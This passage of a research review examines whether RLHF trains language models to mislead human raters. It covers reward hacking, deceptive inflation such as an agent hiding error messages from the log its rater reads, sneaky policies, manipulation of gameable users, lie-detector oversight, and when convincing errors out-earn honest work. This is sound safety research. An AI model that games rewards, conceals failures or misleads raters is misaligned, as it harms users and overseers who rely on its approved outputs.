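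The largest gap is that no people rated the new policy's answers. Chandna and colleagues argue that a policy has to exploit the reward model before it can mislead people, so a policy that becomes more accurate has probably not learned to mislead. This is plausible, but it doesn't follow, because a policy that is right on 72% of questions could have become more convincing on the 28% it gets wrong, even while its accuracy improved. Checking this would require measuring the new policy's FPR, which nobody has done.

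They also tested only the general reward, and on only one of the two tasks. They acknowledge these limits and attribute them to a tight academic budget. Each run needed eight A100 graphics processors for about three days.

### The authors' reply

Wen and colleagues replied in a statement published with *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, the LessWrong version of the critique. They say the flaws in the reward were part of the design. They argue that people with little time can't check every answer against a long article, so a reward model that doesn't see the article imitates realistic supervision. They note that popular training software commonly cuts long inputs, and that many companies can't afford to train on long texts even if the leading laboratories can. They did not prompt the policy to deceive, train it on examples of deception or explicitly reward deception.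 In their view, using a reward that the policy can exploit doesn't mean they intended the resulting behaviour.

They are right about intention. Real rewards are always flawed, and if using one counted as deliberately inducing misbehaviour, no experiment could show that misbehaviour arises by accident.

The argument from realism is weaker. A hurried rater who has the passage can still look up a quotation, as the raters in this experiment could. Such a rater will sometimes catch a policy that invents quotations, which a reward model without the passage can never do. The people whose judgments trained the task-specific reward model weren't hurried either; according to the original paper, they had no time limit. Rushed supervision also doesn't justify keeping the policy from reading the story, and the only reason given for that in the reply is that shortened inputs are common.

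Wen and colleagues also cite earlier studies that withheld the passage from judges. One is *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), which supplied the human judgments for their task-specific reward. But as Chandna and colleagues point out, its judges had other help, such as a tool that verified quotations and, in some conditions, an opponent who argued for the other answer. Even then, when a single adviser became more persuasive, the accuracy of language-model judges fell, because persuasion helped wrong advisers more than right ones. This precedent makes the reading result less surprising, though the set-up is still unusual.

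The reply also calls the experiment a "model organism", meaning a model built to exhibit a problem so that researchers can study it. A reader commenting on the LessWrong version objects that the paper presented its set-up as natural, and that later papers cite it that way. In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues still cite the paper as showing that RLHF can encourage convincing but false outputs, without mentioning the critique.

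### What survives for the reading task

The human measurements are still valid, because the critique doesn't challenge the blinding, the matched questions or the raters' verdicts. The raters had the passage even though the reward model didn't. A policy trained to score well with a reward model that couldn't check its arguments learned to write arguments that also misled people who could check them, at least when those people had three minutes. This was far from certain in advance, since many tricks that exploit a reward model look absurd to people.

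Kirchner and colleagues found a similar transfer from models to people. They trained a "sneaky" policy to write wrong solutions that a small model would accept, and as training went on, people also became worse at judging its solutions. Because the researchers rewarded the policy for being wrong, the experiment is evidence that tricks learned against a model can also work on people, but not that ordinary training produces such tricks.

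The claim that a standard pipeline produced the effect is wrong for this task, because a developer training a model to answer questions about documents would not normally hide most of the document from it. The flat accuracy is also uninformative, because the policy had so little chance to improve. The 24-point rise in the FPR is best treated as an example of what can happen when the reward is given without any way to check the facts, and it may well be larger than the rise under ordinary training.

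Approval and correctness can also diverge when no text is withheld. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the policy learned to exploit the judge even though the judge saw the whole problem.

### What survives for the programming task

The programming result is less in doubt. Chandna and colleagues found that the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. They suggest that the limit may have pushed the policy towards dense programs that people find hard to read. But they did not rerun this task with the faults fixed, and on LessWrong they write that they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect.

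The gold-reward control supports them on that last point. The policy trained on all of the tests became more accurate, and its programs were easier to judge. If the control used the same limits, shortened problems and short programs were not enough to mislead raters.

The length limit could still explain why the programs became less readable. The reward came only from running two tests, so a confusing program got no more reward than a clear one. Confusing code may have helped to fool the raters, but that can't be why the policy learned to write it.

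A more serious weakness is that the reward did not come from people's verdicts. Wen and colleagues watched how raters checked programs and then built a reward with the same blind spot. A policy rewarded for passing two easy tests unsurprisingly passes the easy tests that raters write. The correlation of 0.59 suggests that the imitation was reasonably close, and a reward model trained on these raters' verdicts would probably have inherited much of this blind spot. But nobody has trained one, so the experiment shows what happens if a reward has the raters' blind spot, not how closely a learned reward would reproduce it.

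Even so, the programming experiment is the better of the two as evidence that training on something like human approval can raise the FPR, though it used one small policy, ten raters and a ten-minute limit.

### A decisive replication

A replication would first have to separate the effects of the changes that Chandna and colleagues made together. Researchers could keep the model and prompts the same and vary whether the policy and the reward model each read the full passage, which gives four conditions. Running each condition three times would take about 36 days on a machine like the one Chandna and colleagues used. A large AI company could easily afford this, but it would be expensive for a university group.

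The reward should also come from the supervision that the reply describes. Researchers could collect verdicts from people who have the passage and three minutes to judge, train a reward model on those verdicts, and have other people from the same pool rate the trained policy under the same conditions. If hurried supervision causes the gap between approval and correctness, the gap should appear in this experiment even though nobody hides the passage from the raters.

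Raters would have to judge answers from every condition, including correct ones, so that the study can report the true-positive rate as well as the FPR. The matched-wrong comparison is worth keeping, but it needs more questions. If full access to the text halved the effect, the FPR would rise from 41% to 53%. By the formula used earlier for audits, detecting that rise would take about 265 questions that both policies get wrong. If the policies are right 49% and 72% of the time and their errors are unrelated, researchers would need about 1,850 questions to find that many. They can use the answer key to pick out the 265 before paying any raters.

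Two controls would make the results easier to interpret. The first is a gold-reward run that rewards the argument as well as the answer, perhaps by crediting a persuasive argument only when the answer is right, as Kirchner and colleagues did with their "helpful" policy. The second is a policy trained to be convincing and wrong, like their "sneaky" one, which would show how far these raters can be misled. Without this second control, a flat FPR might mean only that the study could not have detected a rise.

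If the false positive rate (FPR) rose when the reward model was given full passages and trained on hurried raters' judgments, Wen and colleagues' original claim would hold, whatever the flaws in the first test. If it rose only when the reward model lacked the passage, the practical lesson would be much narrower: developers should not reward arguments that the reward model cannot check.

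## Telling learned misleading apart from ordinary reward hacking

Wen and colleagues concluded that training had taught their policies to mislead people. They measured a rise in the false-positive rate (FPR), but several things can raise that rate without making a policy better at misleading anyone. Learned misleading means that training has made the policy better at getting the raters themselves to approve wrong answers, whether or not anything like intent is involved.

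### Four things a policy might learn

A policy can exploit the automatic reward in ways that raters would reject. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a judge scored answers to science questions against a rubric. One policy increasingly earned credit by stating that its answer met the rubric, without supplying the required content. By step 600, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of its answers for such language. When the same judge regraded the flagged answers and was told to give no credit for these claims alone, the policy's overall score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. In the late collapse that Rentschler and Roberts observed, the policy's reasoning became formulaic and disconnected from the problem, which a person reading it would probably notice.

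A policy can also drift into a fixed blind spot, a feature such as length or polish that raters overvalue in almost any answer. The raters' instructions may cause this. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a policy with a strong judge and a rubric. Judges that used the rubric preferred the trained policy, while judges that compared the answers without it preferred the original model. Training had made the answers more complete, which the rubric rewarded, but less accurate and less concise.

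A third possibility is that the policy becomes generally better at getting wrong answers past raters. Its answers might contain more consistent arguments, plausible but invented evidence, or mistakes where raters seldom look, and no single feature would explain why raters approve them.

Finally, a policy can mislead on purpose. It does this when it has information that an answer is wrong but gives the answer anyway because raters are likely to approve it. The text of an answer rarely shows whether this has happened, because an accidental error can look the same as a deliberate one. In Wang's experiment, for example, a judge accepted a solution that correctly worked out the numbers 5, 8 and 28 but gave their sum as 31 instead of 41.

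| What the policy learns | Training reward | Raters' approval | Evidence that would identify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| To exploit the reward in ways raters reject | Rises | Flat or falls | Raters reject the outputs that earn high rewards |
| To use a fixed blind spot | Rises | Rises | The FPR falls back when researchers remove the feature or warn raters about it |
| To get wrong answers past raters in general | Rises | Rises | The FPR stays high whichever single feature researchers remove |
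| To mislead on purpose | Rises | Rises | The policy's behaviour depends on whether it expects raters to catch the error |
| To be correct more often | Rises | Rises | Gold labels improve |

Approval data alone can separate only the first row from the rest, and only when the raters' verdicts are distinct from the training reward. If a judge's approval is the reward, it rises in all five rows, and even the crudest exploit looks like success until someone else reads the answers. Gold labels then separate improvement from the other rows, although a policy can improve and exploit a blind spot at the same time.

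Exploiting a fixed blind spot differs only in degree from gaining a general ability to mislead. If raters overvalue anything that sounds plausible, that is a single blind spot, but it is so broad that a policy exploiting it would have a general ability to mislead. One practical test is to warn the judge and see whether the exploit still works. In *OPD Before RL*, one sentence of instruction halved the score, so that exploit was narrow. Zhou's judge, by contrast, was told to recompute each answer and still approved most of the wrong ones.

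### Overestimation error and deceptive inflation

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, define misleading behaviour mathematically, without reference to intent. They consider a person who rates an AI agent but sees only part of what it does. Let $G(s)$ be the true value of a sequence of events $s$, and let $G_{\text{obs}}(s)$ be the value the person expects after seeing the visible part. The overestimation and underestimation errors are

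$$E^+(s)=\max\bigl(0,\;G_{\text{obs}}(s)-G(s)\bigr), \qquad E^-(s)=\max\bigl(0,\;G(s)-G_{\text{obs}}(s)\bigr)$$

Averaging over everything a policy $\pi$ does gives $\bar E^+(\pi)$ and $\bar E^-(\pi)$. The same averaging turns $G$ into the policy's true performance $J(\pi)$, and $G_{\text{obs}}$ into its apparent performance $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$. A policy shows deceptive inflation relative to a reference policy if

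$$\bar E^+(\pi) > \bar E^+(\pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) > J_{\text{obs}}(\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The person overestimates the policy more, and the policy looks better. Lang and colleagues also define overjustification, in which the person underestimates the policy less but its true performance is lower. They compare it to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting explaining last week's work, which leaves the supervisor better informed but leaves no time to plan what comes next.

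Their main theorem says that whenever training on such feedback leads to the wrong policy, it produces at least one of these problems. Apparent performance minus true performance equals $\bar E^+ - \bar E^-$. The policy that looks best has higher apparent performance and lower true performance than the truly best policy, so this difference is larger for the policy that looks best. That policy must therefore have a higher $\bar E^+$, which is deceptive inflation, a lower $\bar E^-$, which is overjustification, or both. The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same observations, and that neither policy is best by both standards.

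In one example, an agent has to install two pieces of software, and the person rating it sees only a log. The agent can add a command that hides error messages. If the log doesn't mention the second installation, the person can't tell whether the agent skipped it or hid a failure. If the person thinks a hidden failure is unlikely enough, training favours hiding errors. In a small simulation, the agent switched between hiding errors and installing normally exactly where the theory predicted.

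For yes-or-no verdicts, where a correct output has a value of 1 and a wrong one 0, $\bar E^+$ is the share of all outputs that are wrong but approved, and $\bar E^-$ is the share that are correct but rejected. The difference between them is the approval gap.

Deceptive inflation can occur without a rise in the FPR, because $\bar E^+$ is a share of all outputs. In the earlier example of 1,000 outputs, raters approved 540 of 600 correct outputs and 120 of 400 wrong ones. Suppose training leaves only 550 correct but makes them so clear that raters approve all of them, while still approving 30% of the wrong ones. Approvals rise from 660 to 685, and wrong approvals rise from 120 to 135. This counts as deceptive inflation, although raters are no more likely than before to approve a wrong output.

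The result also depends on the reference policy. In AXRP's *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* (2024), Emmons, who worked on the paper, says that the reference policy provides both a counterfactual and a baseline for human error. Even the best possible policy may have some overestimation error, because raters make mistakes about every policy. The theorem uses the truly best policy as its reference, which no experimenter has. In practice, experimenters can use the starting checkpoint to measure everything that changed during training, or a gold-reward control, which is better for measuring what the raters' reward caused.

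### From a higher false-positive rate to learned misleading

The inference from "the FPR rose" to "the policy learned to mislead" needs four premises, and each has its own control.

| Premise | What may have happened if it is false | Control |
|---|---|---|
| The errors compared are equally hard to spot | Training removed the easy errors and left the hard ones | Compare errors of the same kind, or have both policies argue for the same wrong answer |
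| Raters, time and information are unchanged | Raters became more trusting, hurried or worse informed | Have one pool of raters judge all checkpoints blind and in mixed order, or use a frozen judge |
| The policy could have earned the reward by being right | Convincing errors were the only way to earn more reward | Train with the same recipe on gold labels |
| The effect carries over to raters who did not shape the reward | The policy learned the quirks of one rater or reward model | Have new raters, or judges from other model families, score the same outputs |

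### When the mix of errors changes

Suppose raters approve 10% of obvious errors and 60% of subtle ones, and training removes 250 obvious errors but leaves the other wrong outputs unchanged.

| | Obvious errors | Subtle errors | Wrong outputs approved | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 300 | 100 | 30 + 60 = 90 | 22.5% |
| After training | 50 | 100 | 5 + 60 = 65 | 43.3% |

The FPR nearly doubles, although the policy is no more persuasive and raters approve fewer wrong outputs than before. A measure of discrimination doesn't help. If raters approve 90% of correct outputs both times, $d'$ falls from 2.04 to 1.45, even though the raters are just as good at catching each kind of error. Overestimation error is a better measure here. With 1,000 outputs, it falls from 9% to 6.5%.

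When researchers can sort the errors by kind, they can calculate an FPR for each kind and average the rates, weighted by the starting mix of errors. That gives 22.5% both before and after training, so there is no sign of learned misleading. The people sorting the errors must not know the raters' verdicts, because they may otherwise call an error subtle just because raters missed it, which would make the correction circular.

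Wen and colleagues compared only the questions that both policies got wrong. Doing the same in the table would leave 50 obvious and 100 subtle errors at both checkpoints, and the apparent effect would disappear. But two wrong answers to the same question can contain different errors. Suppose both policies write faulty programs for the same 150 problems. At the start, 100 of the programs contain both an obvious and a subtle fault, and the other 50 only a subtle one. Raters approve 10 of the first group and 30 of the second, or 27% overall. Training then repairs every obvious fault, and raters approve 60% of all 150 programs, the same rate as for the second group before. The matched FPR has more than doubled, even though the policy only fixed mistakes.

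Training a control policy on gold labels would help to interpret such a rise. If the control still makes the same subtle errors when it reaches the same accuracy, the rise is probably a by-product of improvement. Researchers can also hold the error constant by giving both checkpoints the same wrong conclusion and asking each to argue for it. Any difference in approval must then come from the argument, although a policy may argue differently for a conclusion it didn't choose.

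Another useful control is to sample many answers from the starting model and check whether it already makes the errors that later earn rewards. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, did this with small programming models. One set of runs earned rewards for passing about three tests per task, and a matching set for passing about 105 other tests. In the runs with few tests, false positives reached their long-run share within the first steps and never grew, and the models already produced the same wrong programs before training. Zhang audited all 2,821 rewarded false positives from one model and found that about 48% were wrong code. Most of the rest resulted from faults in the tests. On new tasks, the final scores of the two sets of runs differed by a fraction of a percentage point.

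Zhang interprets this to mean that training selected errors the model already made, with no sign that the model learned to exploit the tests. A test suite is much simpler than a human rater, and the models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, so the result is mainly useful for showing what the absence of learned misleading looks like.

However, finding the errors in the untrained model doesn't by itself rule out learned misleading. Zhou had a judge pick the best of 16 programs from an untrained model. This widened the gap between approval and correctness from 20 points for a single program to 59, while the share of correct programs rose only from 27% to 29%, even though all the errors came from the untrained model. A policy that learns to give the answers such a judge would pick has become better at getting wrong answers approved, even if it never produces a new kind of error.

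### Raters and what they can see

Blind rating in mixed order can keep the raters constant, but their information is harder to hold constant because the policy can change it. In the installation example, the log contains less after training because the agent has learned to hide its failures. This is part of how the agent misleads raters, so a study shouldn't correct for it. Raters should have the same access before and after training, such as permission to read the log, but the policy should be free to affect what the log contains. A second group of raters could then judge the same outputs with a complete log. If the rise in the FPR disappears for them, it came from missing information. If it persists, the policy has probably learned to present its failures more convincingly, or its remaining errors are harder to spot.

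### Whether the policy could have been right

If a policy has no way to learn the right answers, producing more convincing errors may be the only way to earn more reward. A rise in the FPR is still real in that case, but it is weak evidence of what training does when honest improvement is possible. Chandna and colleagues based their critique on this problem, because the policy in Wen and colleagues' reading task couldn't see most of each story.

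Wang's gold-reward control shows that flat accuracy under a judge can mean different things for two policies trained in the same way. Wang trained policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on primary-school mathematics, using 12 combinations of policy and judge. Average accuracy on held-out problems never rose more than 4 points above its starting level in any combination. With gold labels as the reward, the larger policy gained 5.4 points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6) and the smaller one gained 2.2 points (95% interval −1.5 to 5.9). The judge's reward therefore seems to have prevented the larger policy from making an improvement that was possible with the same training recipe. For the smaller policy, flat accuracy under a judge is uninformative, because it may have stayed flat under any reward.

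A fall in accuracy is easier to interpret. The smaller policy's accuracy dropped from 33% to 9% under one small judge and to 2% under another, while the runs rewarded with gold labels ended at 32%. The gold labels hadn't produced a clear gain, but the comparison still shows that the judges' rewards caused the drop.

With only two gold-reward runs per policy, a study could easily miss a modest gain. A study should therefore first check that the starting policy sometimes answers correctly, then continue the gold-reward run long enough to see a clear improvement.

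### Raters who did not shape the reward

Scoring the same outputs with new raters can show whether the policy learned something about raters in general or only about the one that trained it. Zhou's policy also became more successful with judges from other model families. After training, judges from three families all newly accepted 255 wrong answers, and in 117 of those cases none of the three had accepted the initial answer. The wrong answers that Zhou's frozen judge approved also became shorter on average, so a preference for length can't explain the effect.

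Zhou then rewarded a policy only when all three judges approved. The share of its wrong answers that all three approved rose from 41% to 73%. The share approved by a larger judge, which was not used in the reward, rose from 56% to 85%, and accuracy did not improve. Adding judges to the reward pushed the policy towards errors that judges in general miss.

This is the best evidence of a general gain against language-model judges, but no people rated the answers. Judges that had to write their own answer first still caught nearly all the errors. The policy had learned to get past judges that assess an answer by how it looks, which is a narrower skill than getting past judges in general.

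Mahmoud and colleagues obtained a different result with a weak training judge, GPT-4o-mini. They calculated the share of rubric criteria newly credited by this judge at each checkpoint that three stronger judges all rejected. Over training, that share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. It showed no upward trend with a strong training judge. Much of what the policy learned from the weak judge therefore didn't carry over to the stronger judges, which suggests that the policy was exploiting the reward.

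This measure can't detect the most successful cases of learned misleading, because a wrong claim counts as exploitation only if all three stronger judges catch it.

Training made the weak judge's mistakes more frequent but barely changed the proportions of each type. The judge kept crediting answers that met only part of a criterion, left a required point unstated or merely touched on the right topic. One would expect this pattern if the policy were drifting into the judge's fixed blind spots. However, the six types, which a language model helped to define, were coarse, so a more persuasive version of the same mistake would have gone into the same category.

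A policy that does well with new raters may have improved generally, or it may be exploiting a blind spot they share with the original raters. If most people overvalue polish, a policy that has learned only to polish its answers will do well with both groups. Failure with new raters is also ambiguous, because experts may see through an answer even if the original raters could not. The new raters therefore need ability, time and information similar to those of the original raters.

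### What a policy inherits from a judge's errors

A policy may also have memorised wrong answers that a judge happened to approve, which would raise the FPR only on the training problems. In Yue and Vance's 814 runs, where models could answer a factual question or say "I don't know", little of this carried over to new questions.

On the training questions, a judge approved its own policy's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. On new questions, the difference was 3 points. Yue and Vance also built a grader that approved an arbitrary 35% of wrong answers. After training, it approved 83–85% of its policy's wrong answers to the training questions, but only 35–36% on new questions, the rate expected by chance. The policy had only memorised which wrong answers the grader approved, though results from the training questions alone would make it seem extremely good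 at misleading the grader.

The form of an answer did carry over. When a grader favoured long answers, the policy gave longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. A judge's tendency to reject answers to a whole kind of question carried over too, as with the capitals of former states. To confirm the cause, Yue and Vance changed a grader's verdicts on 12 correct training answers about such capitals. When the grader accepted all 12, one policy declined to answer 5% of the new questions about former states that it had previously answered correctly, compared with 90% when the grader rejected all 12.

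The policy declined to name 62–95% of the capitals that its own judge would have accepted. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it gave the right capital about 95% of the time, so training hadn't erased the information. A majority vote of five judges didn't prevent the loss of correct answers, since the judges were uncertain in the same way.

These doubts made the policy too cautious rather than misleading. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) tests the opposite mistake, in which a checker accepts wrong answers. For each of 64 problems, the checker accepted the right answer and one wrong answer, and the researchers varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer. The policy exploited the checker more when more problems shared a wrong answer, even though the checker's false positive rate stayed constant. Giving each problem its own copy of the model removed the effect, so it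 came from training on one problem changing how the policy answered others. Whether exploitation rose or fell overall also depended on the size of the training steps.

The two studies suggest that a judge's overall error rate poorly predicts what a policy will learn from that judge. Errors that follow a simple pattern are more dangerous than scattered ones because the policy can apply the pattern to new problems. Persuasive tactics belong to the form of an answer, which may be why they spread so easily in Kenton and colleagues' experiment, where policies wrote full solutions. In Yue and Vance's experiment, policies could write at most 32 tokens, which left almost no room for an argument, and a penalty kept them close to the starting model. Their finding that wrong approvals do not spread to other problems may therefore not hold for essays or long proofs.

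### How the result depends on the environment

Even a careful comparison can give opposite answers in settings that seem alike. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters to satisfy simulated users. Half of the users were "gameable", meaning they rewarded short-sighted advice that would harm them later, such as a young fashion model who wanted to hear that smoking was a good way to stay thin. The researchers measured how much more harmfully a trained model treated gameable users than other users.

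When the policy acted as a therapist, larger models were less harmful, with a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and harm. Larger models were more harmful when a general-purpose chatbot gave advice on similar matters (+0.81) and on political questions (+0.72). A researcher who had studied only one of these settings would have drawn a confident conclusion about model size that was wrong for another.

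Eshuijs and colleagues traced the reversal by changing the advice setting one step at a time. Telling the chatbot it was a therapist removed the link between size and harm. The correlation came close to the therapy result only when the researchers also described the vulnerable users explicitly and removed differences in writing style. Larger models seem to respond more cautiously to a clear warning, but they are better at detecting that a user wants validation and at exploiting it.

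Size did not explain why the larger models were less harmful in the therapy setting. Two 7-billion-parameter models that had received no safety training became about as harmful there as the smallest chat models. The researchers also could not use the models' answers before training to predict which ones would turn harmful.

The study also checked whether the policies could have earned their rewards with less harm. Gameable users' satisfaction depended partly on harmless features, such as whether the chatbot asked them questions, and larger models in the therapy setting earned high rewards with much less harmful advice. The reward therefore allowed harm but did not require it. A gold-reward control tests for the same condition in tasks with right answers.

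A policy that treats gameable users differently has learned more than a uniform habit, but this isn't evidence that it acts on purpose. Training rewarded validation when a user's message asked for it, and a learned association between such requests and validation is enough to explain the behaviour. The experiment also measured harmful advice rather than wrong answers that raters approve. A language model played the users, and its ratings agreed poorly with those of another model, so real people might have rewarded different behaviour.

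The result still affects how researchers should choose raters for a study of the FPR. If the policy can tell trusting users from sceptical ones, it may mislead only the trusting ones, and an average over all raters will understate the effect on them. If the test prompts lack the cues that distinguish users, the effect may not appear at all. Researchers can test for this by including these cues in the prompts, varying them at random and calculating the FPR separately for each group.

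## Designs that could reveal an approaching capability threshold

To find out whether developers' raters will cope with the next, more capable policy, researchers have to define failure and test more than one level of ability. A study that finds one policy has learned to mislead raters isn't enough to predict this.

### Three meanings of "threshold"

A capability threshold can mean any of three events:

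- Raters stop discriminating. They approve the policy's wrong outputs as often as its correct ones, so TPR − FPR is zero and the area under the ROC curve is 0.5.
- Convincing errors pay better than honest effort. The policy earns more reward by making its answers look right than by trying to get them right.
- Expert audits fail too. Experts with plenty of time and good tools also approve wrong outputs about as often as correct ones, so their labels no longer reveal what the raters miss.

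Raters become a poor guide well before the area under the curve reaches 0.5, so developers shouldn't wait until then to act. Wang, for example, refused to train against any newly added judge that scored below 0.60. Detecting when expert audits fail requires a source of truth that doesn't depend on experts, such as a proof checker or the outcome of a forecast.

The most important event for training is when convincing errors start to increase the policy's reward, because from then on, optimizing for approval moves the policy away from correctness.

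### When convincing errors start to pay

Suppose a policy's honest attempts at a task are right 40% of the time, and raters approve 90% of its correct outputs and 30% of its wrong ones. Its average reward is

$$0.40 \times 0.90 + 0.60 \times 0.30 = 0.54$$

The policy could instead put some of that effort into persuasion, for example by checking its work less and polishing the explanation more. Suppose it is then right only 30% of the time. If raters still approve 90% of its correct outputs and a share $F$ of its wrong ones, it earns $0.27 + 0.70F$. This exceeds 0.54 once $F$ passes about 39%.

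At that point, raters still approve correct outputs more than twice as often as wrong ones. Their $d'$ is 1.57, compared with 1.81 for honest attempts. A study designed only to detect a collapse in discrimination would miss the problem, even though training would already favour the less accurate policy.

More generally, let $c$ be the share of honest attempts that are correct and $\Delta$ the loss of correctness that persuasion causes. If TPR stays the same, the break-even rate is

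$$F^* = \text{FPR} + (\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})\,\frac{\Delta}{1-c+\Delta}$$

where FPR is the rate for honest attempts. This rate is always below TPR as long as honest attempts have an FPR below TPR, so convincing errors start to pay before raters lose all discrimination.

The break-even rate is lowest on hard tasks, because the less often a policy is right, the fewer sure approvals it gives up by neglecting correctness. If persuasion lowers correctness by ten percentage points, the break-even rate is 50% when honest attempts are right 80% of the time and 70% when they are right 95% of the time.

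If persuasion doesn't reduce correctness, any rise in the false positive rate increases the policy's reward. The policy then does the same work but presents it more persuasively, so approval rises while correctness stays flat.

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small model on mathematics with several different judges. The model learned to exploit the judge in 12 of 21 runs on problems it could rarely solve, but in none of 12 runs on easier ones. The reason they give is that their training method compares each answer with others to the same problem, so a wrongly approved answer counts for more when few of the others earn a reward.

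### Ability and tendency

A policy's ability to gain rater approval through convincing errors can differ from its tendency to produce them, because training reinforces only what the policy tries.

Lyu and colleagues listed 14 kinds of empty or meaningless answer that judges sometimes accept. Before training began, they measured how often the model produced each kind and how often the judge accepted it (the judge's false positive rate, or FPR). The original model almost never gave such answers (19 times in 174,760 samples), so the researchers first made each kind more common, by amounts unrelated to its FPR. They then multiplied the model's rate for each kind by the judge's FPR for it. In all 12 of the main runs where exploitation occurred, the model first exploited the kind with the highest product. The FPR alone identified the right kind in 6 of the 12 runs, and the model's rate alone in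 2.

The model had collected between 234 and 804 rewards for a given kind of answer before it began to exploit it. A policy that rarely tries a trick may therefore take a long time to learn it, and a short experiment would miss the danger. The forecasts covered only the first kind of answer the model exploited. In several runs, the model later switched to another kind with a higher false positive rate.

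No person would accept these answers, so the experiment concerns ordinary reward hacking. The researchers also had the list of tricks in advance, and persuasive arguments are much harder to list. But the result is still good evidence that testing only the raters, or only the policy, gives a poor forecast.

A policy can also be able to cheat even if it rarely does. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained models to write programs using a reward based on flawed tests. When they switched to reliable tests, visible cheating stopped. When questioned, the models could still identify what the flawed tests missed, and cheating returned quickly when the flawed reward was restored.

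### Comparisons within one training run

The simplest design compares a policy before and after training, as Wen and colleagues did. With good controls, it can show that training raised the false positive rate for one policy and one group of raters. It can't show whether a more capable policy would produce a larger effect, because it gives no trend. A change in the mix of errors can also produce the same result.

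Checkpoint curves give more warning. If raters' ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones falls steadily while approval rises, developers can stop the run before correctness drops. But a late checkpoint may be more capable than an early one, and it has also had longer to adapt to these particular raters. A forecast for the next policy depends on which of these made the late checkpoint's errors harder to catch.

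Having the same raters judge an equally correct checkpoint trained on the gold reward can help separate the two, because that checkpoint hasn't adapted to the raters.

### Ladders of model size

Researchers can also train several models of different sizes with the same raters and training recipe. This comes closer to answering the question developers care about, since the larger models stand in for future ones.

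Raychev and colleagues compared story-writing policies of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. With a judge that reasoned before scoring, the largest policy reached the highest quality but declined earliest, peaking at around step 130, compared with around step 320 for the 4-billion-parameter policy. The two smallest peaked near the end of the recorded period. With a judge that answered directly, larger policies simply did better.

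The first result could mean that more capable policies exploit a fixed judge sooner. It could also mean that larger models learn faster and so pass through the same rise and fall in fewer steps. Raychev and colleagues accept that their curves don't identify a mechanism. Plotting quality against KL divergence, as Gao, Schulman and Hilton did in 2022, would help separate the two explanations.

Larger models can also be easier to supervise if the raters' tools improve with them. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, used a detector that reads a model's internal activity and sends suspicious answers to a more reliable reviewer. With the detector set to catch 99% of deceptive answers, the rate of undetected deception after training was 34% for a 1-billion-parameter model and 14% for a 405-billion-parameter model.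 Honest and deceptive answers were easier to tell apart from the internal activity of the larger models.

That trend depends on training the detector on the right data. When the researchers trained detectors on other datasets and set them to catch 90% of deceptive answers, the detectors also flagged between 43% and 67% of a Qwen model's honest answers, compared with 1.9% for a detector trained on matching data. The lies in this test were also visible in the conversation, so a careful reader could have found them without the detector. A threshold measured for unaided raters may not apply to raters with such tools, and vice versa.

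Researchers need large samples to extrapolate from a size ladder. Suppose the break-even rate is 38.6%, as in the example, and the newest model's convincing errors have a measured FPR of 36%. With 1,000 wrong outputs, the 95% confidence interval runs from 33% to 39%, so researchers couldn't tell whether the model had already passed break-even. They would also have to estimate the break-even rate separately for each model, because it depends on how often honest attempts succeed.

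### Ladders of rater strength and time

A cheaper design keeps the outputs the same and varies the raters. Non-specialists might judge them in one minute, ten minutes or an hour, followed by specialists with and without tools. If more time lets raters tell correct outputs from incorrect ones again, developers can pay for it. If specialists do little better than hurried non-specialists, developers have few ways left to improve the ratings.

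Giving groups of raters different amounts of time to check answers can provide early warning, because the raters with the least time should fail first. If raters given one minute fail with this year's policy and raters given ten minutes fail with next year's, researchers can estimate how much more checking time raters need for each gain in ability. That estimate assumes that more capable policies make the same kinds of errors. As with sandwiching, a rater who is short of time may be a poor model for one who lacks the concepts needed to check the answer.

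Having new raters score old outputs shows only whether tricks learned against one group work on another. Researchers have to train a new policy on stronger raters' approval to find out whether those raters could guide training safely. Kirchner and colleagues did this with checking models of different sizes, training policies to get wrong solutions past each one. After the first round of improvements to the checking models, no attack within 8,000 training steps succeeded against a checking model with a hundredth of the policy's computing power. A checking model with a thousandth remained vulnerable to some attacks until the fourth round.

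However, size is only a rough guide to a judge's strength. Three of the judges in Wang's experiments had 7 or 8 billion parameters, but policies fooled them to very different degrees. The final fooled fraction (the rise in FPR as a share of the largest possible rise) was 0.37 for the Qwen judge, 0.67 for the Llama judge and 0.85 for the OLMo judge. Researchers building a ladder should therefore rank raters by how well they judge this policy's outputs before training.

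### The gap account and the judge account

If exploitation gets worse as policies improve, the cause may be the policy's ability relative to the rater's. This gap account implies that developers can keep approval reliable by improving raters as fast as policies. The judge account holds that the amount of exploitation depends on the rater's own weaknesses and little on the policy's ability.

Varying only the judge can't separate the effect of the judge's own ability from the effect of its disadvantage relative to the policy. Kenton and colleagues found in a debate training experiment that a weaker judge led to faster exploitation, but weakening the judge also widens that disadvantage. To separate the two effects, researchers need a crossed design that tests policies of several strengths with raters of several strengths, in every combination.

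Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, provide the main case for the gap account. They had language models play games in which one model tries to evade the control of another, tested nearly all pairings, and gave each model a separate Elo rating for each role. The odds of successful oversight depend on the difference between two ratings:

$$\frac{P(\text{overseer wins})}{P(\text{overseer loses})} = 10^{(E_{\text{overseer}} - E_{\text{overseen}})/400}$$

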